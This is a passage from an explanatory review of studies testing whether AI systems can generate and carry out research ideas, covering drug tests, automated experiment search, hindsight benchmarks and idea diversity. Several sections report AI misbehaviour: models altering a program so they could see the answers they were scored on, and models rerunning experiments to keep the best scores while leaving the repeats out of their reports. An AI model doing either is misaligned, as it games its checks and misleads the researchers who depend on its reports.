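One cause of the fall was that the agent proposed experiments that were too expensive to run as proposed. Six of the agent's ideas, and none of the human ones, called for experts or native speakers to rate a model's answers, and the researchers used a model as the judge instead. A reviewer of one such proposal had singled out the native speakers as a possible major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished project complained that they were missing. The conclusions did not change, however, when all six ideas were removed from the analysis.

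The larger cause seems to be that reviewers of proposals tend to assume the method will work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Reviewers of the finished projects saw that "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for example, did little better than simply prompting a model to show empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons with strong rival methods, unusual measures of success and high computing costs. A careful reader could have found some of these faults in the proposals, but the first reviewers almost entirely overlooked them.

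Individual scores also varied widely around the averages. Among eight projects the team picked at random to publish in full, two machine ideas scored 5.0 and 4.8 overall, close to the best human idea at 5.3, while another machine idea scored 2.3. Several researchers later developed their projects into papers.

All the ideas concerned prompting, where a failed method usually teaches little. One reviewer warned that if a method didn't work, there might not be a paper. A clear negative result about a drug could be much more useful. The model-generated ideas also came from a 2024 model, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models would propose.

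### Drugs tested on cells

In biology, researchers can test a hypothesis in the laboratory without relying on reviewers' opinions. Google's Co-Scientist has been tested this way several times. Gottweis and colleagues limited its search for cancer treatments to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Oncologists then looked at 30 of its top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukemia and picked five, favoring drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse.

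Three of the five drugs, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the survival of leukemia cells. A drug's potency is usually given as its IC50, the concentration that halves the effect being measured, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Binimetinib, which doctors already prescribe for melanoma, had an IC50 as low as 7 nanomolar. But laboratory evidence had already linked these drugs to the disease, so their success is only weak evidence that the system can find new treatments.

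The researchers therefore asked for candidates without such evidence. The experts picked three, nanvuranlat, leflunomide and KIRA6, and only KIRA6 worked. Its IC50 was 13 nanomolar in one line of leukemia cells and 517 and 817 nanomolar in two others. KIRA6 is a laboratory compound, not an approved drug, so it lacks the safety record that makes existing drugs attractive to reuse.

For liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to liver failure, the system proposed targeting proteins that control which genes are active in liver cells. Experts chose three of its top 15 hypotheses, and the team tested drugs against each target on organoids, small clusters of human liver tissue grown in a dish. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced signs of scarring without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs was already approved for another disease.

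| Search | Experts chose from | Tested | Worked in the dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia, drugs with earlier evidence | 30 candidates | 5 | 3 |
| Leukemia, drugs without earlier evidence | a ranked list | 3 | 1 |
| Liver fibrosis, targets | 15 hypotheses | 3 | 2 |

Six successes in 11 tests sounds impressive, but the experts deserve part of the credit, since they decided what to test. It also matters how often drugs chosen in some other way would have worked. If one in three plausible cancer drugs harmed leukemia cells in a dish, then at least one of any three would succeed 70% of the time:

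1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70

That rate is made up, but a single success in three is hard to interpret without knowing the real one. Gottweis and colleagues did include a line of cells without leukemia, which helps separate drugs that attack the cancer from drugs that kill cells generally. They describe the experiments as a viability check that can't replace animal studies and clinical trials.

Researchers tested ideas from FutureHouse's Robin, which runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in more than one round. According to Nature Asia, they applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin identified a process in retinal cells that a drug might improve, and proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma treatment that nobody had suggested for the disease. It then used the results of the first experiment to form its next hypothesis and suggest follow-up experiments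 on how the treatment might work, which pointed to possible new drug targets. Trials are still needed to show whether ripasudil helps patients with the disease.

### A program that tests hundreds of ideas

At 100 hours of a researcher's time per idea, nobody can test thousands of proposals. In machine learning, however, the experiment is itself a program, and a model can write it. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built an executor that takes ideas in ordinary language and returns a score for each. It works in three steps:

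1. An implementer asks a language model to turn the idea into changes to an existing program. The model writes ten versions and gets two chances to repair any that don't fit the program. The implementer keeps the first version that fits.
2. A scheduler finds free processors for the experiment.
3. A worker runs the experiment and records the score, or reports that the program crashed.

The team gave the executor two problems. The first was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model's successful answers. In this case, GRPO was used to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. The second was to train a small language model to a fixed standard in less time.

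For each problem, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas per round for ten rounds. After the first round, some prompts contained earlier ideas that had beaten the starting program, with instructions to propose variants that combined their strengths. Others contained a random sample of earlier ideas, with instructions to propose something completely different. The share of variants grew from round to round.

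| Result | Accuracy in mathematics | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result of 68.8% was the best entry by a student in a Stanford course, while the human result of 2.1 minutes came from a public contest in which experts had kept improving on one another's programs. The search therefore matched a good student but remained far behind the experts.

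The winning idea in mathematics was modest. In the second round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler version of GRPO, without some of its usual corrections, did better on this problem, and then tuned the settings. The 69.4% score may be slightly inflated, since the team chose the best of 500 ideas using the same test questions that produced it.

Most ideas did not help. On the training-time problem, the executor measured each model's prediction error after a fixed 25 minutes, and the starting program scored 3.255. Ideas that required new code did worse on average, scoring between 3.42 and 3.89 depending on which language model proposed them. The best idea reached 3.14. A search needs only one good idea, and here running the experiments identified it without anyone judging the proposals.

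The results of earlier experiments also helped the models propose better ideas. With the same number of attempts, GPT-5 did better in the search than when it proposed every idea independently. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, while Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas in later rounds.

### Training a model to have ideas that work

Si and colleagues also used the executor's scores to train Qwen3-30B to generate ideas. On the mathematics problem, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting crashed programs as zero, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the training-time problem, Qwen3-30B increasingly proposed versions of two simple changes, either replacing one standard component with another or averaging saved copies of a model. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of the 128 by the end of training.

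The reward goes a long way toward explaining this. On the training-time problem, an idea earned 1 divided by its prediction error, or nothing if the program crashed. An idea that always ran and changed nothing would therefore earn 1 / 3.255 = 0.307. An idea as good as the best one the search ever found would earn 1 / 3.14 = 0.318. To be worth proposing, that excellent idea would have to run without crashing at least this often:

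0.307 / 0.318 = 97%

Ambitious ideas usually need more new code, which is more likely to crash. The team found that the code for ideas the model had reasoned about for longer did crash more often, and the model learned to reason less. Early attempts to penalize similar ideas brought no clear improvement.

This failure differs from learning to exploit a model judge, because here the score came from a real experiment. The team had to work to keep the score accurate, since during development models several times changed the program so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. Even with an accurate score, training for a high average favored ideas that were unlikely to crash, whereas a researcher would gladly accept many crashes for one breakthrough.

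These tests were small, and the team did not check whether the best ideas would also help larger models. In 2026 the company Prime Intellect gave a similar problem to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to improve a training program without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful changes all resembled published ones.

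### When nobody supplies the score

Speed and accuracy are easy to measure, but many research questions have no such score, so a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on such questions, using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

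Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on one question, with six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and rented processors for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference. They gave one paper a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' main problem was how they tested their ideas. They used small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, dropped each hypothesis after a weak result, and moved on to a less ambitious one. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The first hypotheses were less of a problem, and the researchers noted that these resembled their own early approaches. The agents also handled the engineering, repairing broken software and running hundreds of experiments with almost no human help.

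A small test can miss a good idea. Suppose a new method raises a model's success rate from 50% to 60%. If a researcher tests the old and new methods on 20 separate examples each, the difference will reach statistical significance only about one time in ten. With 400 examples each, it will do so about four times in five. If an agent drops every hypothesis that fails the small test, it will discard most of its good ones.

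The agents then presented these weak results as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded one of the papers, objected that it tested a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The agents did the equivalent of putting the beds in the hospital example beside the ambulance entrance and reporting that naps don't help. We can't tell from their papers whether the original hypotheses were true.

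Better criticism would not have been enough. Automated reviewers available to the agents raised many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, the automated reviewers reached similar verdicts, and a second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems.

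Some AI-written papers have passed peer review, including a workshop manuscript by the AI Scientist. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and according to Kirgis and colleagues, the system's developers had submitted three manuscripts. If each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, there would be a 97% chance that at least one got in, so the result shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper but not that it usually does. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) reported all four of their attempts to have agents produce a paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth was accepted at a venue that required AI systems as first authors.

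### Giving the model a good idea

When an agent fails, it may have lacked a good idea or failed to make one work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test by the research group Epoch AI that helps to separate these explanations. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of processor time.

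On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting point. But it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at equal training times and excluded gains from breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models' reports suggested otherwise. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If ten runs of the same method vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will be about 1.5 points above the average, so a useless method will seem to work. The models' reasoning included this point, but Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only briefly, and Sol's did not mention them. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation of this kind by their agents, perhaps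 because those agents had no single score to raise.

Epoch then tested models that did not need to invent the method. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably learned about SDPO in training, and in another run the researchers gave Fable 5 the SDPO paper. None of the three matched the original result. Astra came closest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results.

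These models already had a good idea but failed to carry it out. So in the first test, Sol and Fable 5 may also have had good ideas of their own and dropped them, just as Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO.

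## Comparing ideas with what scientists did later

Comparing a model's ideas with what scientists did later takes fewer resources than carrying the ideas out. Researchers pick a past date, give the model only the papers published before it, and compare the model's ideas with the papers that came afterward. Krenn and colleagues did this with pairs of concepts in AI research, and newer hindsight tests do it with whole hypotheses and proposals.

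An idea can succeed in such a test if later scientists pursued it, if their results confirmed it, or if their paper attracted many citations. If a hospital tests the nap idea and finds no benefit, it has pursued the idea but not confirmed it. The loosest tests only check whether an idea's keywords appear in the next year's papers.

### How easily a broad idea matches

Suppose a model reads the sleep research published up to 2023, and journals then publish 1,000 more papers on sleep. If a share p of papers fits an idea by coincidence, the chance that at least one of N papers fits it is:

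1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a model's ideas are compared with 1,000 later sleep papers. "Shift work affects learning" might fit one sleep paper in 200, which gives it a 99% chance of matching at least one. "Nurses whose shifts rotate backward forget drug safety training within a month" might fit one in 20,000, which gives it a 5% chance. Only a match for the second idea would be evidence that the model had anticipated later research.

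A fair test therefore needs a comparison, such as the match rate of ideas from a much simpler method. *AI Idea Bench 2025* (2025) instead uses a multiple-choice test, in which a generated idea has to match the later paper better than it matches any of three decoys, which include closely related earlier work. An idea that only restates the topic or repeats its sources should often match a decoy better.

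### Rediscovering a published hypothesis

Some tests measure whether a model can reach the hypothesis of a single later paper. In *MOOSE-Chem*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, on 51 chemistry and materials papers from 2024. Chemistry PhD students divided each paper into its background, its hypothesis and its "inspirations", the earlier findings that the scientists had combined with the background.

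The system received the background and tried to work out the hypothesis. A mark of 5 meant that it had all the key points, used in much the same way as in the paper. A 3 meant that it had two of them, and a 0 that it had none. The table shows how many papers got each mark, counting the best hypothesis for each:

| Test | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspirations supplied, GPT-4o marking | 28 | 1 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
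| Inspirations supplied, experts marking | 9 | 12 | 22 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| System searches for inspirations, experts marking | 0 | 2 | 19 | 16 | 8 | 6 |

GPT-4o gave full marks for 28 papers, while the experts did so for only 9, so the number of rediscoveries depends heavily on who judges the matches. The last row is closer to real use, although the system searched a library of only 300 papers that included the right ones. For 21 of the 51 papers, its best hypothesis still included at least two key points. That is respectable for a 2024 model, since nearly all the papers came from *Nature*, *Science* or *Nature*'s sister journals.

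However, the experts saw only the four hypotheses per paper that GPT-4o had picked by comparing them with the published answer, an answer that a chemist in 2023 would not have had. In a related run, the system wrote more than 7,600 hypotheses and ranked them itself, but its ranking hardly separated the good ones from the rest. Those that GPT-4o marked 5 came, on average, 49% of the way down the ranking, and those built without any of the right inspirations came 50% of the way down.

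*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 1,386 papers from 12 fields, including physics, law and business, and scored the steps separately. For each paper, a model chose three papers from about 75 candidates, which included the two or three real inspirations. GPT-4o found 45.7% of the inspirations, while random choice would find 4%. Two thirds of the decoys came from distant topics, and models hardly ever chose those, so a fairer comparison is random choice among the rest, which would find about 11%. When given the real inspirations, the ten models tested wrote hypotheses that earned between 43% and 57% of the available marks.

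IdeaBench, a biomedical test from 2024, rates from 0 to 10 how much a generated idea overlaps with the real paper's abstract. According to *FlowPIE* (2026), IdeaBench also has a model rank the paper's idea among the generated ones for novelty and feasibility. A generated idea can do well on this second measure without matching the paper, but the result depends on the model's judgment.

### Scoring ideas by the papers that followed

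Rediscovery tests accept only one answer, though several hypotheses may be equally good. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) instead accepted a match with any later paper. Llama 3.3, an open model, wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. It wrote half of them as a simplified version of ResearchAgent, starting from one paper and retrieving others from before June 2023, and the other half given only the name of the topic.

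Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. A paper matched if it was among the 20 closest to an idea and their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Each paper had a score:

paper's score = 0.6 × citations, scaled from 0 to 1 + 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference

Each idea received the score of its best match, or zero if it had none. Of the ideas written with retrieved papers, 81% matched at least one later paper, and their average score was 0.297. For ideas written without retrieved papers, the figures were 42% and 0.119. A model judge gave the two groups nearly equal scores for overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10) but rated the ideas written without papers as more novel.

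Retrieval's advantage is probably real, but its size depends on an arbitrary threshold. The similarities mostly fell between 0.91 and 0.98, so at a threshold of 0.93 nearly every idea matched something, and the average score with retrieval was only 1.1 times the score without it. At a threshold of 0.965, it was 3.8 times the score without retrieval. Ideas that start from a specific paper may also resemble other papers in wording and level of detail, even if they don't anticipate later research.

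The scores also depend much more on conference acceptances than on citations. The median idea written with retrieved papers scored 0.403, of which 0.4 almost certainly came from the conference bonus. A typical score therefore shows that at least one similar paper was accepted at a leading conference, which is likely in a field as crowded as AI.

### Later papers in the training data

A model can appear to predict a paper that was already in its training data. Llama 3.3's training data runs to December 2023, six months past the cutoff HindSight used to separate past from future. One of Jiang's examples of a successful idea, an adapter for controlling image generators, matched IP-Adapter, a paper with 1,397 citations. IP-Adapter came out in August 2023, so it may have been in the training data. The same model generated both sets of ideas, so this leakage doesn't easily explain the difference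 between them, but it may have raised both match rates.

To prevent leakage, researchers can test a model only on papers published after its training data ends. Liu and colleagues checked for leakage by repeating their test on papers from after July 2024. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose training data ended in June 2024, found 41.5% of the inspirations in the full set and 42.4% in the later papers. If it had been relying on memory, it should have done worse on the later papers. Testing on an unpublished result, like the cf-PICI finding given to Co-Scientist, reduces the risk of leakage further.

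This remedy makes hindsight tests slow. A model trained on text up to mid-2026 has only a few months of later papers to compare its ideas with, so a test that waits 30 months can assess only models that are already out of date.

The question given to a model can also reveal the answer. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write proposals that agree with later research. They used 2,823 machine-learning papers from 2024 for training and 819 from 2025 for testing. For each paper, the model received a research question and up to five earlier papers that had probably inspired the work. To score a proposal, the researchers retrieved the ten most similar papers from 2025, had another model rate how well each one matched the proposal, and kept the highest rating.

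Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. But the research question it was given came from the 2025 paper itself, and that question helped much more than the earlier papers the scientists had read. Before training, the model scored 62.6 with the question alone and 51.3 with the earlier papers alone.

Graduate students preferred the trained model's proposals about as often as proposals derived from real papers on the same questions. In 60 comparisons, they chose each kind 25 times, with 10 ties. They also preferred the trained model's proposals to the untrained model's more often than the reverse, so training seems to have improved how the proposals read, as well as their agreement with later papers. Wang and colleagues used a coding agent to carry out two high-scoring proposals. Both methods improved on their baselines, but two selected successes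 are weak evidence about the rest.

### The excellent idea that nobody took up

Suppose a model proposes in 2023 that a ten-minute nap right after training would halve nurses' medication errors, and that this is true. Nobody runs the study, because sleep laboratories have no access to hospital wards and hospitals have no money for beds. By the end of 2025 no paper matches the idea, so it scores zero, the same as a random pairing of unrelated topics. However, a fashionable idea that forty laboratories tried without success could match forty papers and score well.

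Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored it until 1900. A test with a 30-month window would have given his work no credit.

Jiang calls this problem conformity bias and accepts it as a trade-off. One of the study's main findings is that, among the ideas written with retrieved papers, those that the model judge rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang takes this as a sign that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But conformity bias could produce a negative correlation even if the judge rated novelty perfectly, because the further an idea is from what scientists are already thinking about, the less likely they are to publish it soon.

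If scientists would have reached an idea within a year anyway, a machine that proposes it saves them a year at most. The ideas that would add the most are those scientists would not have had on their own, and they can't appear in later papers unless someone acts on the machine's suggestion.

If a system's specific ideas often match projects that experts later chose to spend months on, the system has probably learned something about which research is worth doing, so its unmatched ideas deserve more attention. This is a good reason to use hindsight tests to compare systems, but a weaker reason to train on them, because the training would reward a model for staying close to the mainstream.

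Citation counts are an imperfect guide to an idea's value. A paper may be cited because its authors are famous, its topic is popular, or others want to refute it. *IdeaReward* removes some of these influences by comparing pairs of papers on very similar subjects that came out within the same three months, and adjusting for the number of days each has been available. One paper in each pair had at least twice the other's citation rate. Given only the ideas, the best existing judge picked the more cited paper 60.6% of the time, and a model trained for the task picked it 72.4% of the time (guessing would give 50%). An idea's content therefore predicts some of the attention it will get, but that attention can still differ from the idea's value.

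### Predicting which idea will work

Another test is whether a model can predict which of two ideas worked better in past experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods compared in the same paper, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety rules. A model read descriptions of both methods, without the results, and predicted which had won on most of the original paper's benchmarks.

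Predicting which of two methods will work better is a much narrower task than producing ideas, because someone else has already thought of both methods and chosen the goal and the measure of success. A forecaster could be right about every pair without being able to propose a method, and the better method in a pair may still be bad.

The test had 1,585 pairs of ideas, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. Models saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they were right both times, so independent random guesses would score 25%. With retrieved papers but no special training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, it scored 77%.

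Wen and colleagues also compared this system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers judged each pair. Their majority verdict was right for 22 pairs, about what guessing would get, and the system was right for 29. The difference of seven pairs could easily be due to chance, but the researchers' score suggests that the task is hard even for people who know the field.

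The most demanding test used unpublished projects from the Stanford execution study. The system correctly predicted whether the new method would beat the standard one in 21 of 33 cases. This is weak evidence that it can judge new ideas. Coin flips would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and always predicting failure would also have scored well if most of the new methods had failed.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, repeated the exercise with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and much smaller models. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. But they divided the ideas into training and test sets within each period, not by date, and the test results were already public, so the models could have read about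 them. This is weaker evidence of forecasting than Wen and colleagues' test. On that test, one of the small models scored 67.5%, still well above GPT-4.1 without special training.

A version that Mule and colleagues trained to explain its choices sometimes justified them by calling one idea more recent, though the descriptions had no dates. The models' skill also carried over poorly to other subjects. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the best of the trained models scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both did better than random guessing but were wrong or inconsistent on more than half the pairs.

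## How varied machine-generated ideas are

Expert ratings, experiments and hindsight tests mostly score ideas one at a time. But a psychologist who asks a model for 100 ideas about nurses' memory needs them to be different from each other as well as good. If all 100 propose a nap before training in slightly different words, the psychologist has only one idea.

Suppose each idea has a 5% chance of working. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

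1 − 0.95^100 = 99%

If each of 100 ideas has a 5% chance of success but all are versions of one idea, they succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is still 5%. If they fall into ten independent groups of ten near-copies, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The expected number of successes is five in both cases, so scoring the ideas separately would not reveal the difference. Near-copies are common in practice and made up most of the Stanford agent's candidates.

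Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that variety in new product ideas matters most to someone who needs one excellent idea and can discard the rest. Variety also seems to help in machine-learning research. In *FML-bench* (2025), a test of research agents, agents that explored more varied approaches tended to get better results than others running on the same language model.

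### Breadth and distance

The usual measure of variety is the average distance between the ideas' embeddings. The cosine distance between two ideas is 1 minus their cosine similarity. A set's breadth is the average over all pairs:

breadth = sum of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs / number of pairs

In the earlier example of embeddings, "naps help nurses remember" is (3, 4), "short sleeps aid recall in hospital staff" is (4, 3), and "zinc slows rust on bridges" is (4, −3). The two sentences about sleep have a similarity of 0.96, so their distance is 0.04. The zinc sentence is 1 away from the first and 0.72 away from the second. The breadth of the set is (0.04 + 1 + 0.72) / 3 = 0.59.

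Without the zinc sentence, the breadth would be 0.04. That sentence is useless to a sleep researcher, but it makes the set much broader, so breadth has to be considered together with some measure of quality. Breadth also depends on the program that makes the embeddings, so figures from different studies are not comparable.

### The largest comparison with human papers

Yixuan Tang and Yi Yang used this measure in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They divided papers from 12 fields into 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power. They then drew 11,520 sets from these areas, each containing five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. Five ideation systems, each running on five language models, received the papers' titles and abstracts and proposed 219,655 usable ideas. The systems were a single prompt, the AI Scientist, ResearchAgent,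 Agent Laboratory (in which a simulated postdoc and PhD student discuss a plan), and a version of Co-Scientist rebuilt from its published description.

A model then extracted the research question and method from every idea and every human paper, so that differences in format would matter less. The table shows the main results:

| Measure | Machine ideas | Human papers | Which human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
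| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 | The starting papers |
| Distance from the center of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers citing at least one of the five |
| Share of the next year's most frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers citing at least one of the five |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 | Later papers citing at least one of the five |

The machine ideas were less broad than the human papers in every field except mathematics, and they were closer to their starting papers in all 12 fields.

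A 7.5% difference in average breadth could come from heavy repetition of one idea or from slightly greater similarity among all the ideas. If 27% of the machine ideas were copies of a single idea and the rest were as spread out as human papers, about 7.5% of all pairs would have a distance of zero, and breadth would fall from 0.599 to 0.554. It would fall by the same amount if every idea were slightly closer to every other.

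Tang and Yang also had a model check what was new in each idea. Most ideas proposed a new method for a research question already in the five papers. Only 10.5% had a question that wasn't in those papers, while 90.4% had a method that wasn't.

### How much the comparison shows

The systems' instructions account for some of the difference in distance. They called for new ideas, but the single prompt also required an idea "grounded in the literature above", and ResearchAgent's prompt required the model to keep one paper as its focus. The later human papers only had to cite one of the five. A paper on hospital staffing that cited a nap study once in its introduction would count as a distant follow-up.

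Starting from five papers also limits how varied the ideas can be. Ideas that combine several papers tend to be more alike than the papers themselves. Scientists draw on far more than five abstracts, and they also learn from their own failed experiments.

Distance is also a poor measure of exploration because ideas can be far from their sources yet similar to one another. Agent Laboratory's ideas were the farthest from the starting papers (0.382) but the least varied of any system's (0.541). Its prompt calls for the machine-learning models and datasets the plan will use, whatever the field. That may have moved ideas about sociology and chemistry away from their sources and toward one another.

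The keyword measure favors the human papers because they came out the following year, when their authors had seen newer work. The citation score is even weaker. Machine ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang averaged the scores of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this method on real papers, its correlation with a paper's own citations was only 0.155. The score for the human papers also appears to be based on their own citations instead of those of similar papers. By the study's formula, a paper with average citations for its area and year scores about 0, so the machine ideas were similar to papers that were cited more than average.

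Four of the five language models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was stronger but produced only about 1% of the ideas, all from 2022 papers. Its ideas had a breadth of 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers, a wider gap than for any of the small models. So the small models' weakness doesn't easily explain the result.

### Why another study found no gap

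Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as those of human authors, but they compared hypotheses about a single puzzle taken from a paper. Tang and Yang had the models find their own question, and compared ideas across a whole research area.

Both results could therefore be right. Models may give varied answers to a question a scientist has already chosen but rarely move to a different question. The low share of new research questions in Tang and Yang's data fits this explanation. But the studies also used different models and different human baselines. One baseline was the hypotheses within a single paper, all written by one team, and the other was papers by many teams, which should vary more.

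Chen, Zhao and Cohan found another kind of sameness in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026). For each of 11,683 papers in machine learning and natural science, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to it. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers and proposed an idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then classified each idea's stated reason for doing the research.

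The main aim of 12.1% of the human papers was to connect separate literatures, methods or kinds of evidence. The share among machine-generated ideas ranged from 47.1% to 64.2%, depending on the model. In a closer analysis of two of the models, "integrate" was the main operation in 34.2% of their ideas, compared with 2.35% of human ones. People were more likely than the models to replace one faulty part of a method, or to separate two things that earlier work had confused. For example, given one paper on naps and one on drug safety training, a model would tend to propose combining them, while a scientist might notice that the memory test in both is too easy.

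The prompt encouraged the models' preference for connecting things by telling them to look for gaps across the papers. But the preference remained when Chen and colleagues tried other wordings, and using summaries of the full papers didn't reduce it either.

Turning on reasoning raised the share of such ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B, and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This result and Bao's can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a set of ideas can cover many subjects and still use the same formula of joining A to B. Switching reasoning on and off in one model is also a cleaner test than comparing different models, although two models are a small sample.

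A better experiment would have independent researchers and several current models, with reasoning on and off, each write one idea from the same five abstracts and one from the same stated puzzle. Without knowing who or what wrote each idea, experts would then group the ideas that make the same proposal. If the models' ideas fell into as many groups as the people's for the puzzle but fewer for the abstracts, the starting material would explain the disagreement. If reasoning models matched the people on both, the choice of models would be the likelier explanation.

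### Different models, similar answers

Asking several models for ideas adds variety only if the models differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

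A similarity of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks beside the 0.1 to 0.2 that the researchers noted for responses to unrelated requests, because any two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the sameness is real but smaller than the original comparison suggested.

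Counting ideas directly also shows strong concentration. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models compared it to a river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study measured how often people use it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

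Chen and colleagues provide a partial comparison with human research ideas. They gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same earlier papers, and the two models' ideas had an average similarity of 0.83 to each other. Their similarities to the idea in the real paper were lower, at 0.72 and 0.78.

### Whether AI narrows whole fields

If many scientists take ideas from similar models, their fields could become narrower. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in 41.3 million natural-science papers published since 1980. It compared equal samples of papers that did and didn't use AI, measuring how much of the embedding space each sample covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less, and there was 22% less engagement among the later papers that built on them. But scientists who used AI published about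 three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't.

Most of this AI was older software for finding patterns in data, not language models, and it did not propose ideas. Such software works best where data are plentiful, and Hao and colleagues found that AI papers clustered in data-rich areas. The papers also share terms such as "network" and "training", which could make their embeddings more similar. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so their narrower range doesn't mean that whole fields had narrowed.

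*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to score higher on both novelty and citations. Each paper can make an unusual combination even if the papers as a group resemble one another. These associations don't show that AI was the cause, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to use it.

Varied suggestions might not keep a field broad. Bao and colleagues suggest that a field could narrow because scientists pick the probable and familiar ideas from whatever a model generates.

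### What makes ideas more varied

The most detailed test of remedies comes from product design. Terwiesch and colleagues compared students' ideas for products costing under $50 with ideas from language models. In each row of the table, breadth comes from a sample of about 100 ideas, except for the 200 student ideas:

| Source of ideas | Breadth |
|---|---|
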